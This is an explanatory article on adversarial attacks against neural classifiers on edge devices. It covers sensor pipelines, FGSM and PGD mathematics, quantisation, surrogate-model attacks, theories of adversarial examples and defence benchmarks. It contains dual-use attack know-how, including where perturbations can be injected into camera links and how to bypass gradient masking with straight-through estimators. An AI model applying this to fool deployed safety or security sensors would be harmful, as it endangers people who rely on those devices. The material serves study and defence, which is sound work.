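# Adversarial perturbations of sensor inputs on edge devices: FGSM and PGD attacks, the exposed sensor path, and the defences that have been tested

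## How an edge device turns sensor data into a decision

An edge device runs its neural network locally, next to its own camera, microphone or radar, instead of sending the data to a cloud service. These devices range from microcontrollers that draw milliwatts to the embedded graphics processors in vehicles. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network give a wrong output, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. The two best-known ways to compute the change, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), both use the gradient of the network's error with respect to its input. Many experiments with these methods start from an image file, but a working device receives its input through a lens, an amplifier, a converter, a cable and several stages of processing, and an attacker has to introduce the change somewhere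 in that chain.

### From the lens to the output pin

One example of an edge device is a small camera that switches on a light when a person stands in front of it. Its processor could be the STM32N6, a microcontroller with a built-in neural accelerator. STMicroelectronics' *Introduction to digital camera interface pixel pipeline for STM32 MCUs* (2025) describes this chip's camera input in detail.

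Light passes through the lens and a mosaic of colour filters onto the pixel array, so each pixel measures a single colour. In the usual Bayer pattern, every two-by-two block of pixels has one red, one blue and two green filters. An amplifier raises the pixel voltages, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns each into an integer. The STM32N6 accepts raw pixels of 8, 10, 12 or 14 bits, or 256 to 16,384 brightness levels. According to *SoK*, a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), many sensors read the array line by line (a rolling shutter). The top and bottom rows of a frame therefore record slightly different moments.

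The sensor chip sends the pixels to the processor in packets over CSI-2, the MIPI Alliance's Camera Serial Interface 2. Each long packet has a header, the pixel data and a 16-bit checksum, which the receiver recomputes and compares to catch transmission errors. A separate two-wire bus, I2C, carries settings such as resolution, frame rate and brightness to the sensor.

The image signal processor (ISP), which can be a circuit or software, then turns the raw sensor values into a colour image. On the STM32N6, it is built into the microcontroller. It replaces defective pixels, corrects the black level, estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from the neighbouring pixels (demosaicing), and adjusts colour and contrast. A further stage averages blocks of pixels to shrink the image, typically to 320 by 240 for the neural accelerator, and writes the result directly to memory.

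The network may need an even smaller image. The person-detection task in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), a standard test suite for microcontrollers, uses a 325 KB network file and an input of 96 by 96 pixels with three colours each, or 27,648 values. Each value can combine many raw pixels, so scaling may reduce a change in one raw pixel to almost nothing. However, Kühr and colleagues describe attacks that hide a pattern in a large image so that it appears only after scaling.

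Before the network runs, the software converts these values to integers. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers (float-32); a quantised network stores its weights and activations as integers, usually of 8 bits (int-8). The standard conversion, in the form that *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) gives, is

q = round(x/s) + z

where x is the real value, s (the scale) is the size of one integer step and z (the zero-point) is the integer that stands for zero. Values that fall outside the integer range end up at its nearest limit. For inputs and activations that range is −128 to 127 in Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers Google's software for running networks on small devices.

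Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, with s = 1/255 and z = −128. A pixel value of 200 out of 255 gives x = 0.784 and q = 200 − 128 = 72. If an attacker brightens that pixel by 8/255, the network receives 80. If the attacker brightens it by only 0.4/255, rounding removes the change and the network still receives 72. Rounding moves a value by at most half a step, as *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) notes. A larger scale covers a wider range of values but also makes that half-step larger.

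The accelerator then computes each layer by multiplying and adding. Google's specification sets s = 1/256 and z = −128 for the final class scores, so an output integer of 0 stands for a score of 0.5. If the output for "person" is 102 (a score of about 0.9), the program sets an output pin high and the light goes on. An adversarial perturbation that lowers the output to −26 (about 0.4) leaves the light off.

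A microphone supplies a waveform, which the software turns into a spectrogram-like grid before the network runs. For keyword spotting, *MicroNets* (2020) cuts one second of sound into 40-millisecond frames, starting every 20 milliseconds, and summarises the spectrum of each frame in 10 numbers. This gives a grid of 49 by 10 values, which is much smaller than the camera image.

Radar data needs more arithmetic before a network can classify it. A common type of radar sends chirps, pulses whose frequency rises steadily. Each echo arrives after a delay, so its frequency is lower than that of the outgoing chirp, by an amount proportional to the object's distance. A Fourier transform over each chirp separates the echoes by distance. A second transform, across a series of chirps, uses the phase shifts caused by movement to separate the echoes by speed. The result is a range-Doppler map, a grid of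 distance against speed, which a network can classify much as it would a picture.

### How large a change, and how much the attacker knows

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that small computed changes to an image can make a classifier fail, and that the same change can fool a network trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) attributed this weakness to the largely linear behaviour of networks and introduced FGSM, which exploits it with little computation.

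If x is the original input and δ is the perturbation, the network receives x + δ. Researchers measure the size of δ with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The attacker limits it to epsilon (ε), for example 8/255 of a pixel's full range. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σδᵢ²), so it measures the perturbation as a whole.

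The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. If an attacker shifts all 27,648 values of the person detector's input by 8/255, the L∞ norm is 0.03 and the L2 norm is about 5.2. If the attacker instead raises one value from black to full brightness, both norms are 1. The single-value change is therefore far larger by the L∞ norm but smaller by the L2 norm. Epsilon describes faint changes across the whole image well, but it is a poor measure of a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal.

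Ordinary sensor noise can be as large as an adversarial perturbation without doing the same damage, because the direction of the change matters. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Szegedy and colleagues found that random sampling around an image was an inefficient way to find adversarial examples, so they had to search by optimisation.

The usual score for the outcome is adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the network still classifies correctly. It means little without the attack, the norm and the epsilon beside it. It also depends on what the attacker knows, for which Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, a study of attacks on microcontroller networks, distinguish three levels:

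- white-box: the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights and, for a quantised network, every scale and zero-point;
- gray-box: the attacker sees only the output scores;
- black-box: the attacker sees only the final label.

Kühr and colleagues use "gray-box" more loosely, to mean partial knowledge of the system. An attacker without white-box knowledge can train or obtain a surrogate model and compute the perturbation on it. The attack then depends on transfer, which means that adversarial examples computed on one model also succeed on another.

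### Four places where a perturbation can enter

An attacker can enter the chain at four points, which differ in what they must get access to and how precisely they can then control the data.

| Entry point | What the attacker must have access to | Control over the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. The scene | A place in the sensor's view or hearing; no contact with the device | Coarse: colours, shapes or sounds, subject to light, angle and distance |
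| B. The sensor and its analogue or power circuits | A position from which light, sound or radio waves reach the hardware, or contact with its supply or control wires | Coarse to moderate: stripes, tints, glare, noise |
| C. The link to the processor | The cable or circuit-board tracks, with a device attached to them | Exact, for each raw pixel |
| D. The processor's memory after the link | The ability to run code on the device or write to its memory | Exact, for each value in the processed image |

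At A the attacker hangs up a printed pattern, projects an image or plays a sound. Kühr and colleagues list physical attacks with ranges from under 1 metre to under 100 metres. The attacker doesn't set pixels directly, and a pattern that works from one angle must still work after the lens, the ISP and the resizing have altered it. Several of the attacks in their survey also need white-box knowledge or specialised equipment, which is one reason they rate those attacks as low risk.

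Entry point B covers signals that act on the hardware itself. Flickering light combined with a rolling shutter draws stripes across the frame, sound can shake a movable lens, and a strong lamp whites out the picture. The same survey gives ranges from under 10 centimetres for sound to under 10 metres for several light attacks. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used electromagnetic signals on the analogue part of the sensor. This changes the picture before any digital integrity check can apply, so a checksum computed afterwards matches the corrupted picture. Entry point B also includes false I2C commands, because they alter gain or exposure before the frame leaves the chip.

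For C, Ideguchi (2025) describes in *Overview of security problems for CMOS Image Sensors for Automotive* how an attacker opens the vehicle, fits a device to the line between sensor and computer, and injects image data. The attack works only if the data carries no message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. MIPI has since developed a security framework to close this gap. The attacker can control the image as finely as the raw data allows, but the ISP and resizing still process it afterwards. Kühr and colleagues found only one study of this kind and gave the attack their lowest risk rating, because it needs several pieces of purpose-built hardware, a team of experts and a position within 10 centimetres. That rating is for cars, and an attacker has far more time to open a camera on an unattended wall.

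At D the attacker can write the numbers that FGSM or PGD produces, up to the rounding in the quantisation step. Gaining that access is the hard part. Kühr and colleagues point out that such attacks often depend on first breaking in through another component, although the attacker may then work remotely. An attacker with that much control may also be able to overwrite the network's output or the state of the pin, which would be simpler than computing a perturbation.

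An experiment that adds a perturbation to a stored image and feeds it to a network corresponds to an attack at entry point D in which the attacker has already broken in. Costa and Pinto, who use this method themselves, say that digital attacks dominate the literature. Their results provide evidence about how fragile the network is, but little about how an attacker would deliver the perturbation to a device in use.

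### What differs from a cloud service

The obvious difference between an edge device and a cloud server is physical access. A cloud provider keeps its servers behind locked doors, while an edge device hangs on a wall or sits in a field, where anyone who can reach it unobserved has access to B and C. However, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, points out that local processing reduces exposure to attacks over the network.

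The model is on the device as well. An attacker can buy an identical unit and try to read the network out of its memory. If this works, they have white-box knowledge of every unit of that type. Some devices lock the model in a protected part of the processor, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite many demonstrations of how to bypass this protection. Even if the readout fails, the attacker can run as many test inputs as they like through their own unit, with no operator watching.

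Limited computing power also restricts which defences a device can run. *Edge Impulse* (2022) gives timings for keyword spotting on small boards. On an Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, the int-8 version took 139 milliseconds to prepare the audio and 323 milliseconds to run the network, against 2,866 milliseconds for the float-32 network. On a Raspberry Pi Pico, even the int-8 version took 1.7 seconds in all, longer than a one-second clip lasts. A defence that runs the network twice would be inconvenient on the Arduino and unworkable for continuous listening on the Pico. The attacker doesn't face this limit, because they can compute a perturbation in advance on a desktop machine.

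According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, Huckelberry and colleagues came to a similar view in an earlier survey of microcontroller systems. Huckelberry's team judged masking, obfuscation and the encryption protocol TLS too demanding for such chips, but considered adversarial training (training the network on adversarial examples) feasible because most of the work is done before the device leaves the factory.

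Finally, models on edge devices are harder to update than models in the cloud. A cloud operator can replace a model for every user at once, but the maker of an edge device has to get new firmware onto each unit, and some units may have no regular connection. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list heavier maintenance among the drawbacks of running models on the device. A perturbation that works against one version of the network can keep working as long as that version is in use.

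## The mathematics of FGSM and PGD

An attacker who has a copy of the person detector must still decide how to change each of its 27,648 input values. FGSM and PGD both use the gradient of the loss for this. The loss, L(x, y), is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input x to raise the loss. The software that training uses to adjust the weights and lower the loss can also compute the gradient for the attack, because backpropagation gives the slope of the loss for every input value in a single backward pass.

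### One step: FGSM

For a small change δ, the loss is roughly linear in δ:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ, one entry of the gradient ∇L, is the slope of the loss for input value i. The attacker may move each value up or down by at most ε. Each term contains only one δᵢ, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The term is then worth ε|gᵢ| in both cases. Putting all the choices together gives FGSM:

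x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε‖g‖₁. The L∞ limit allows every value to change by the full ε, so the best change depends only on the signs of the slopes, and a pixel with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope. Under an L2 limit, the best change is instead parallel to the gradient, δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as "Fast Gradient L2".

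For a linear score the formula is exact. Suppose a detector computes s = w·x + b and reports a person when s is positive. To hide a person, the attacker subtracts ε from every input value with a positive weight and adds ε to every input value with a negative weight, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* includes a test of this case on a logistic regression classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

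Take the person detector's input, so n = 27,648, and let every weight be +0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 8/255, the score shifts by

27,648 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 8.7

If each value instead moves by 8/255 with a randomly chosen sign, the average shift in the score is zero and the standard deviation is √27,648 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.05. The attacker's n contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to n times a single contribution. Random contributions mostly cancel, so their sum typically grows only with √n. The attacker's shift is therefore √n times the standard deviation of the random shift, here about 166 times. For noise to shift the score by 8.7 in a typical case, it would have to move each pixel value by more than five times its full range.

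This is also why training on random noise prepares a network poorly for an attack. A network that Goodfellow's team trained on images with random noise of ±ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network without such training.

A white pixel can't become brighter, so the attacker clips the perturbed image to the valid range, which makes the actual shift somewhat smaller than ε‖w‖₁. The range differs between networks, so an epsilon means little without it. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* uses a network whose inputs run from −1 to 1. One step of an 8-bit pixel is 2/255 on that scale, so the tutorial's smallest nonzero epsilon, 0.01, is about 1.3 steps, and its largest, 0.15, is about 19.

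### Many steps: PGD

FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and then moves the full distance. If the loss surface bends along the way, the gradient's signs may no longer be right by the end. In the 2018 survey, the error rate under FGSM on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, stayed at about 63–69% even as epsilon grew sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 pixel steps.

PGD takes shorter steps and measures the slope again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

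xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, the return to the permitted range. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point whose every value lies within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project: if a value is now more than ε from the original, set it to the nearest permitted value, xᵢ − ε or xᵢ + ε.
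5. Clip each value to the valid range of the input.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then start again from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

PGD has "descent" in its name because the attacker raises L by descending on −L. FGSM is the special case with one step, α = ε and no random start. PGD can cross the whole permitted range from any starting point only if the number of steps times α is at least 2ε. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, this takes eight steps.

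A loss with two inputs shows PGD's advantage over FGSM. Let L(u, v) = u − 2u² + v, let the original input be the origin, and let ε = 0.5, so |u| and |v| may not exceed 0.5. The slopes are 1 − 4u for u and 1 for v. Both are positive at the origin, so FGSM moves to (0.5, 0.5). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1 there, but the actual loss is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. A shorter FGSM step would do worse, because the loss rises along the entire diagonal from the origin to (0.5, 0.5).

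PGD from the origin with α = 0.125 takes this path:

| Step | u | v | Slope for u | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 |

At u = 0.25 the slope for u is zero, so u stays there while v continues to its limit. The resulting loss, 0.625, is the highest in the permitted square. From this starting point, u lands exactly on 0.25. From most others, it would step back and forth across 0.25, which lowers the final loss by at most 0.03 in this example. A smaller α reduces this shortfall but needs more steps.

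On a real network nobody knows the highest possible loss, so the attacker can't tell whether PGD has found it. Mądry and colleagues looked for indirect evidence on networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes). The loss levelled off after a few steps. For several images they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points, and the final losses were close together, without extreme outliers, although the final points were far apart. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, but they concede that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

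Adversarial accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on a network's true robustness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) makes this point about attacks in general. PGD takes more computation than FGSM, since 20 steps from each of 10 starting points need 200 gradients and FGSM needs one. Model makers also use PGD to generate examples for adversarial training.

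### Any wrong answer, or a particular one

So far the attacker has only pushed the network away from the correct label. This is an untargeted attack, and any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a label t and lowers the loss for it, so the sign in the formula changes:

x_adv = x − ε·sign(∇L(x, t))

PGD changes in the same way, with a minus sign before α. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Kurakin and colleagues extended FGSM into a targeted and iterative version in 2016.

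Targeted and untargeted attacks are identical for the person detector because it has only two labels, so pushing it away from "person" pushes it towards "no person". With more labels, they can differ a lot. An untargeted attack on a voice-controlled lock might turn "stop" into "no", which doesn't help the attacker if only "open" moves the bolt. Some targets are also harder to reach than others. Goodfellow's team started from random noise and took one gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. The step always succeeded for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes.

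The success rate of an untargeted attack therefore can't be used as the success rate of a targeted attack. It may also overstate the practical damage if it counts confusions between labels that trigger the same action on the device.

### What integers do to the gradient

Both attacks need slopes, and rounding leaves none they can use. In the earlier example, the conversion q = round(x/s) + z turned a pixel of brightness 200 into the integer 72. If x rises, q stays at 72 until x has risen by half a pixel step, then jumps to 73, so the graph of q against x is a staircase. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on quantised microcontroller networks, explains that the slope is exactly zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps.

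Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive stages, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. A quantised network rounds values at its input and between its layers, and the slope of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere. The computed gradient is therefore zero for every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged. Adversarial examples still exist, but gradient masking makes the network appear immune.

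Rounding removes a change smaller than half a quantisation step, but ε = 8/255 is eight whole steps. The input conversion therefore does little to stop an attack of the usual size. Its main effect is to prevent the attacker from calculating the perturbation in the ordinary way. In PGD with a small α, rounding after every iteration may also erase each update. The attacker can avoid this by keeping fractional values until the end and rounding once.

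An attacker can get round the staircase with the straight-through estimator, which engineers also use to train quantised networks. The forward pass keeps the rounding, so the loss is that of the real integer network. The backward pass replaces the staircase with a straight line, taking the slope of q as 1/s within the integer range and 0 beyond it, where q no longer changes. Over eight steps the staircase and the line rise by the same amount, so the approximation is reasonable for a perturbation of that size. It is less accurate for changes of about one step, or for networks with far fewer integer levels. The method is white-box, so it suits an attacker who has read the model file from the device's memory.

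An attacker who can't read the model file can use a surrogate model instead. Huckelberry and colleagues sent 50,000 images to the target, recorded only the label returned for each, and trained an ordinary float-32 network on these pairs until it agreed with the target on 82–84% of inputs. The surrogate has usable gradients, so the attacker can run FGSM and PGD on it normally and then try the resulting images on the device. The attacker needs suitable images, a way to feed them in and a way to observe the labels. The attack can still fail, because perturbations that work on the surrogate may not transfer to the target. A float-32 version of the target model, if the attacker can find one, is likely to be a better surrogate because its weights are nearly the same.

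Exact gradients cannot be calculated for quantised networks, and Huckelberry and colleagues describe white-box attacks on these networks as blocked for that reason. However, the straight-through estimator supplies approximate gradients, and FGSM can use them if enough of their signs are correct.

### Gradients through the preprocessing

The input x in these formulas is the array that enters the network. TensorFlow's tutorial resizes a photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, scales it and then computes the gradient, so the perturbation applies to the prepared image, not the original file. An attacker with access to the processor's memory (entry point D) needs only this perturbation. An attacker on the cable (C) changes raw pixels instead, and has to know how each of them affects x.

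Write the raw data as r and the preprocessing as P, so that x = P(r). By the chain rule, the slope of the loss for raw pixel j is

∂L/∂rⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ)·(∂xᵢ/∂rⱼ)

The first factor is the gradient from before, and the second describes the preprocessing. Suppose the chip averages blocks of four by four pixels, so each raw pixel contributes a sixteenth of the result. If the attacker brightens one pixel by eight levels, the average rises by half a level, and rounding may remove the change. If they brighten all sixteen by eight levels, the average also rises by eight. FGSM on the raw data shifts all sixteen pixels in the same direction, because their slopes have the same sign. A fine pattern that alternately brightens and darkens neighbouring pixels would cancel out in the average.

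Some perturbations of the processed input can't be produced by any change to the raw data. A two-by-two block of a Bayer sensor holds four measurements, from which demosaicing produces twelve colour values. An attacker who controls only the four measurements can't set all twelve values independently. Sound is similarly restricted. In the keyword spotter described earlier, each 40-millisecond frame overlaps the next by half, so a change to one frame also changes its neighbour.

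The problem of zero slopes recurs in other stages. If the ISP treats an isolated bright pixel as defective and replaces it, small changes to that pixel do not affect the output. The attacker can again replace such a stage with a smooth approximation, but needs to know or guess the stage's settings.

### Why adversarial examples exist

FGSM came out of a theory about why networks have this weakness. Szegedy and colleagues had tentatively compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are extremely rare in any random sample yet close to every point. They attributed this to the strong non-linearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow's team argued instead that networks are too linear. Components such as the ReLU (which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero) consist of straight pieces, so many tiny contributions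 can add up as they do in the linear score above. Their evidence included the success of FGSM and the finding that wrong labels persisted over a wide range of epsilons along the FGSM direction, which suggests that adversarial examples are not rare, isolated points.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score of the unperturbed image also grows with the number of pixels, so extra pixels give the attacker no relative advantage. They enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they needed a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels. They also built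 a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. Half of each image was noise and the other half was plain black or plain white, and only a visible change to the plain half could change the classifier's answer.

This objection holds for enlarged images, where each new pixel repeats its neighbours and so also adds to the ordinary score. It is weaker if the weights follow a fine pattern that ordinary images don't share, because the contributions of an ordinary image then largely cancel, while those of the attacker's perturbation all add up. High dimension is dangerous only with weights of that kind, and the linear explanation doesn't show why training should produce them.

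Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes tilts until it lies close to the data. Suppose two classes sit at u = 1 and u = −1, and a second value v is always near 0 in the training data. The sign of u classifies this data correctly, and so does the sign of u + 10v. Starting from u = 1 and v = 0, an attacker must lower u by more than 1 to fool the first classifier, but can fool the second by lowering both values by only 0.1, since 0.9 − 1 is negative. Tanay and Griffin found that adversarial examples were weaker in linear classifiers trained with stronger regularisation, which penalises weights like the 10 on v. Their mathematics covers only the linear case, so the tilted boundary is an analogy for deep networks.

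*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the linearity assumption directly by dividing the line between an image and its FGSM version into the exact segments on which a network is linear. If Goodfellow's assumption held strictly, both images would lie on the same segment. Instead, the line crossed many segments, and in one set of normally trained networks the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many as a random direction. The gradient at the original image also differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250% on average. Networks with adversarial training were more linear, with up to five times fewer segments, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that too much linearity makes networks vulnerable.

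These measurements rule out strict linearity around an image, but FGSM can still work because it needs only a higher loss at the end of the step, even if the loss doesn't rise steadily along the way. Mądry and colleagues also found that successful perturbations matched the original gradient less as epsilon grew, which fits PGD's advantage over a single step. The linear explanation still holds in that many small aligned contributions add up. Later work has tried to explain what those contributions are.

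In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the data. They define a feature as any function f(x) of the input, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation. They argue that many useful features are not robust. These features are real patterns that help to classify ordinary images, but people don't notice them, and an attacker can reverse their correlation with the label by changing the input slightly.

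In their main experiment, they took each training image, chose a target label at random, and computed a targeted perturbation so that a standard network gave that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled images, and it achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The new network can only have learned this from the perturbations, so the perturbations for "cat" must contain patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats.

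The experiment shows only that some perturbations carry useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite adversarial examples that Nakkiran constructed without such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are, reasoning that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

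Other papers study how the network represents features internally. A layer with n numbers can represent more than n features if it gives them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This works well when few features are active at once, but each active feature leaks slightly into the others. An attacker can activate many unrelated features a little, so that their leaks add up in the feature that decides the answer. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear score, with features in place of pixels. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability increased more than threefold as superposition formed in small artificial networks, though its authors were hesitant to apply this to real networks.

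Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects adversarial vulnerability and whether adversarial training affects superposition. In toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 numbers, increasing superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training them on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to estimate superposition indirectly. So the evidence that superposition *causes* vulnerability comes from toy networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the work to transformer image classifiers and concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

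The feature and superposition accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space. On an artificial dataset where the researchers chose in advance which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation instead. They take all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence and estimate how many independent directions this set extends in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available directions, compared with roughly 20 at most for natural images of the class. A set that extends in nearly every direction is close to every image, so a small step is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks,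 the more robust ones had smaller sets. This is a correlation, and adversarial training could shrink the set as a side effect of making the network robust. Even in the most robust networks, the sets extended in about 250 directions, on a measure that gives about 10 for natural images.

Gorton and Lewis say that none of these explanations has won general acceptance. For an attacker with a surrogate model, they differ in practice over whether adversarial examples should transfer to the target. Goodfellow's team attributed transfer to networks learning similar weights from similar data. They tested a much simpler linear classifier on adversarial examples made for a deep network, and when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared non-robust features, which a network can learn whatever its design. On either view,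 a float-32 surrogate trained on similar images should share much of the weakness of the int-8 network on the device. Adversarial bugs depend on one network's particular weights, so an attacker has less reason to expect them to transfer.

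## Software experiments on camera, audio and radar classifiers

Among tests on stored data, those on photographs have the longest history and a public ranking that uses a fixed attack. Audio and radar experiments are harder to compare because some alter the raw signal and others alter an image computed from it.

### Photographs

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four fools the network. The main ranking uses CIFAR-10 images and ε = 8/255. WideResNet-28-10, a standard network without a defence, correctly classifies 94.78% of the ordinary test images and 0.00% of the attacked ones.

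Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results of 186 models with adversarial training from this ranking. Of these, 166 faced an attack with an L∞ limit, and their average scores were as follows:

| Images | Models | ε | Accuracy on ordinary images | Adversarial accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 98 | 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 38 | 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
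| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 30 | 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection, a WideResNet-94-16, classifies 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.28% of attacked images correctly. Adversarial training can therefore bring a network from no resistance to this level. The defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points.

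The networks in this ranking are much larger than those on a microcontroller. WideResNet-28-10 has about 36.5 million weights, which would need over 36 MB even at one byte each, while the person detector's whole file is 325 KB. The ranking shows how well adversarial training works when memory is plentiful, so small int-8 camera models need to be tested separately.

AutoAttack is a stricter test than PGD alone. One of the defended networks in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) had an adversarial accuracy of 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at ε = 8/255. Another network, trained on plain FGSM examples, classified 84.89% of ordinary images correctly but none that AutoAttack had altered.

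The number of steps matters too, because a weak attack can make a defence's adversarial accuracy look high. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated the tests of several published defences on 100 images each. One defence, which combined several networks, had an adversarial accuracy of 48% under 10 steps of PGD and zero under 100. They also found that the PGD code in four widely used software libraries was faulty because it returned the last image of the search even when only an earlier one had fooled the network.

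### Raw images and the ISP

All these attacks change the finished colour image. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) tested whether a perturbation in the raw pixels can survive two hardware image signal processors (ISPs), the ARM Mali C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2.

The researchers displayed pictures on a monitor, photographed them with an industrial camera and added the perturbation to the raw data. The altered data went through the ISP to an image classifier. Because hardware ISPs supply no gradients, the researchers approximated each one with a differentiable model and computed the attack through that model. This approximation provides the second factor in the chain rule given earlier.

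A harder version of the attack had to make the same raw file produce a chosen wrong label after one ISP and leave the prediction unchanged after another, with the same classifier behind both. Its loss function was a weighted sum of two terms, one for each ISP. With 30 steps of size 50 and ε = 2,000, the attack fooled the classifier behind the chosen ISP in 92% of cases.

The epsilon of 2,000 applies to raw sensor values, so its relative size depends on their bit depth. It is about 3% of a 16-bit range (0 to 65,535), almost the same as 8/255, but nearly half of a 12-bit range. The limit may also have had no effect, since 30 steps of 50 can move a value by only 1,500 from where it started.

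The 92% result shows that an attacker can get a computed perturbation through real image-processing hardware. Phan and colleagues designed their perturbations to fail on other cameras, so the result doesn't show that a perturbation for one camera normally fails on another. It still gives an attacker a reason to practise on an identical unit with the same ISP and, ideally, the same settings.

In a further experiment, Phan and colleagues perturbed the picture on the monitor, with ε = 0.08, and let the camera photograph it through a lens. The attack succeeded 0.1% of the time when they computed the perturbation as if the camera passed the picture on unchanged, and up to 95% of the time when they included a model of the lens, sensor and ISP. The second perturbation was also easier to see, although both had the same ε limit.

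The attacks targeted randomly chosen labels, so the 0.1% does not measure how often the first perturbation caused some other mistake. The 95% was achieved under favourable conditions, with the camera on a tripod and aligned with the centre of the monitor. Still, the difference between the two figures is too large to ignore when interpreting experiments that leave out the camera.

### Speech and other sounds

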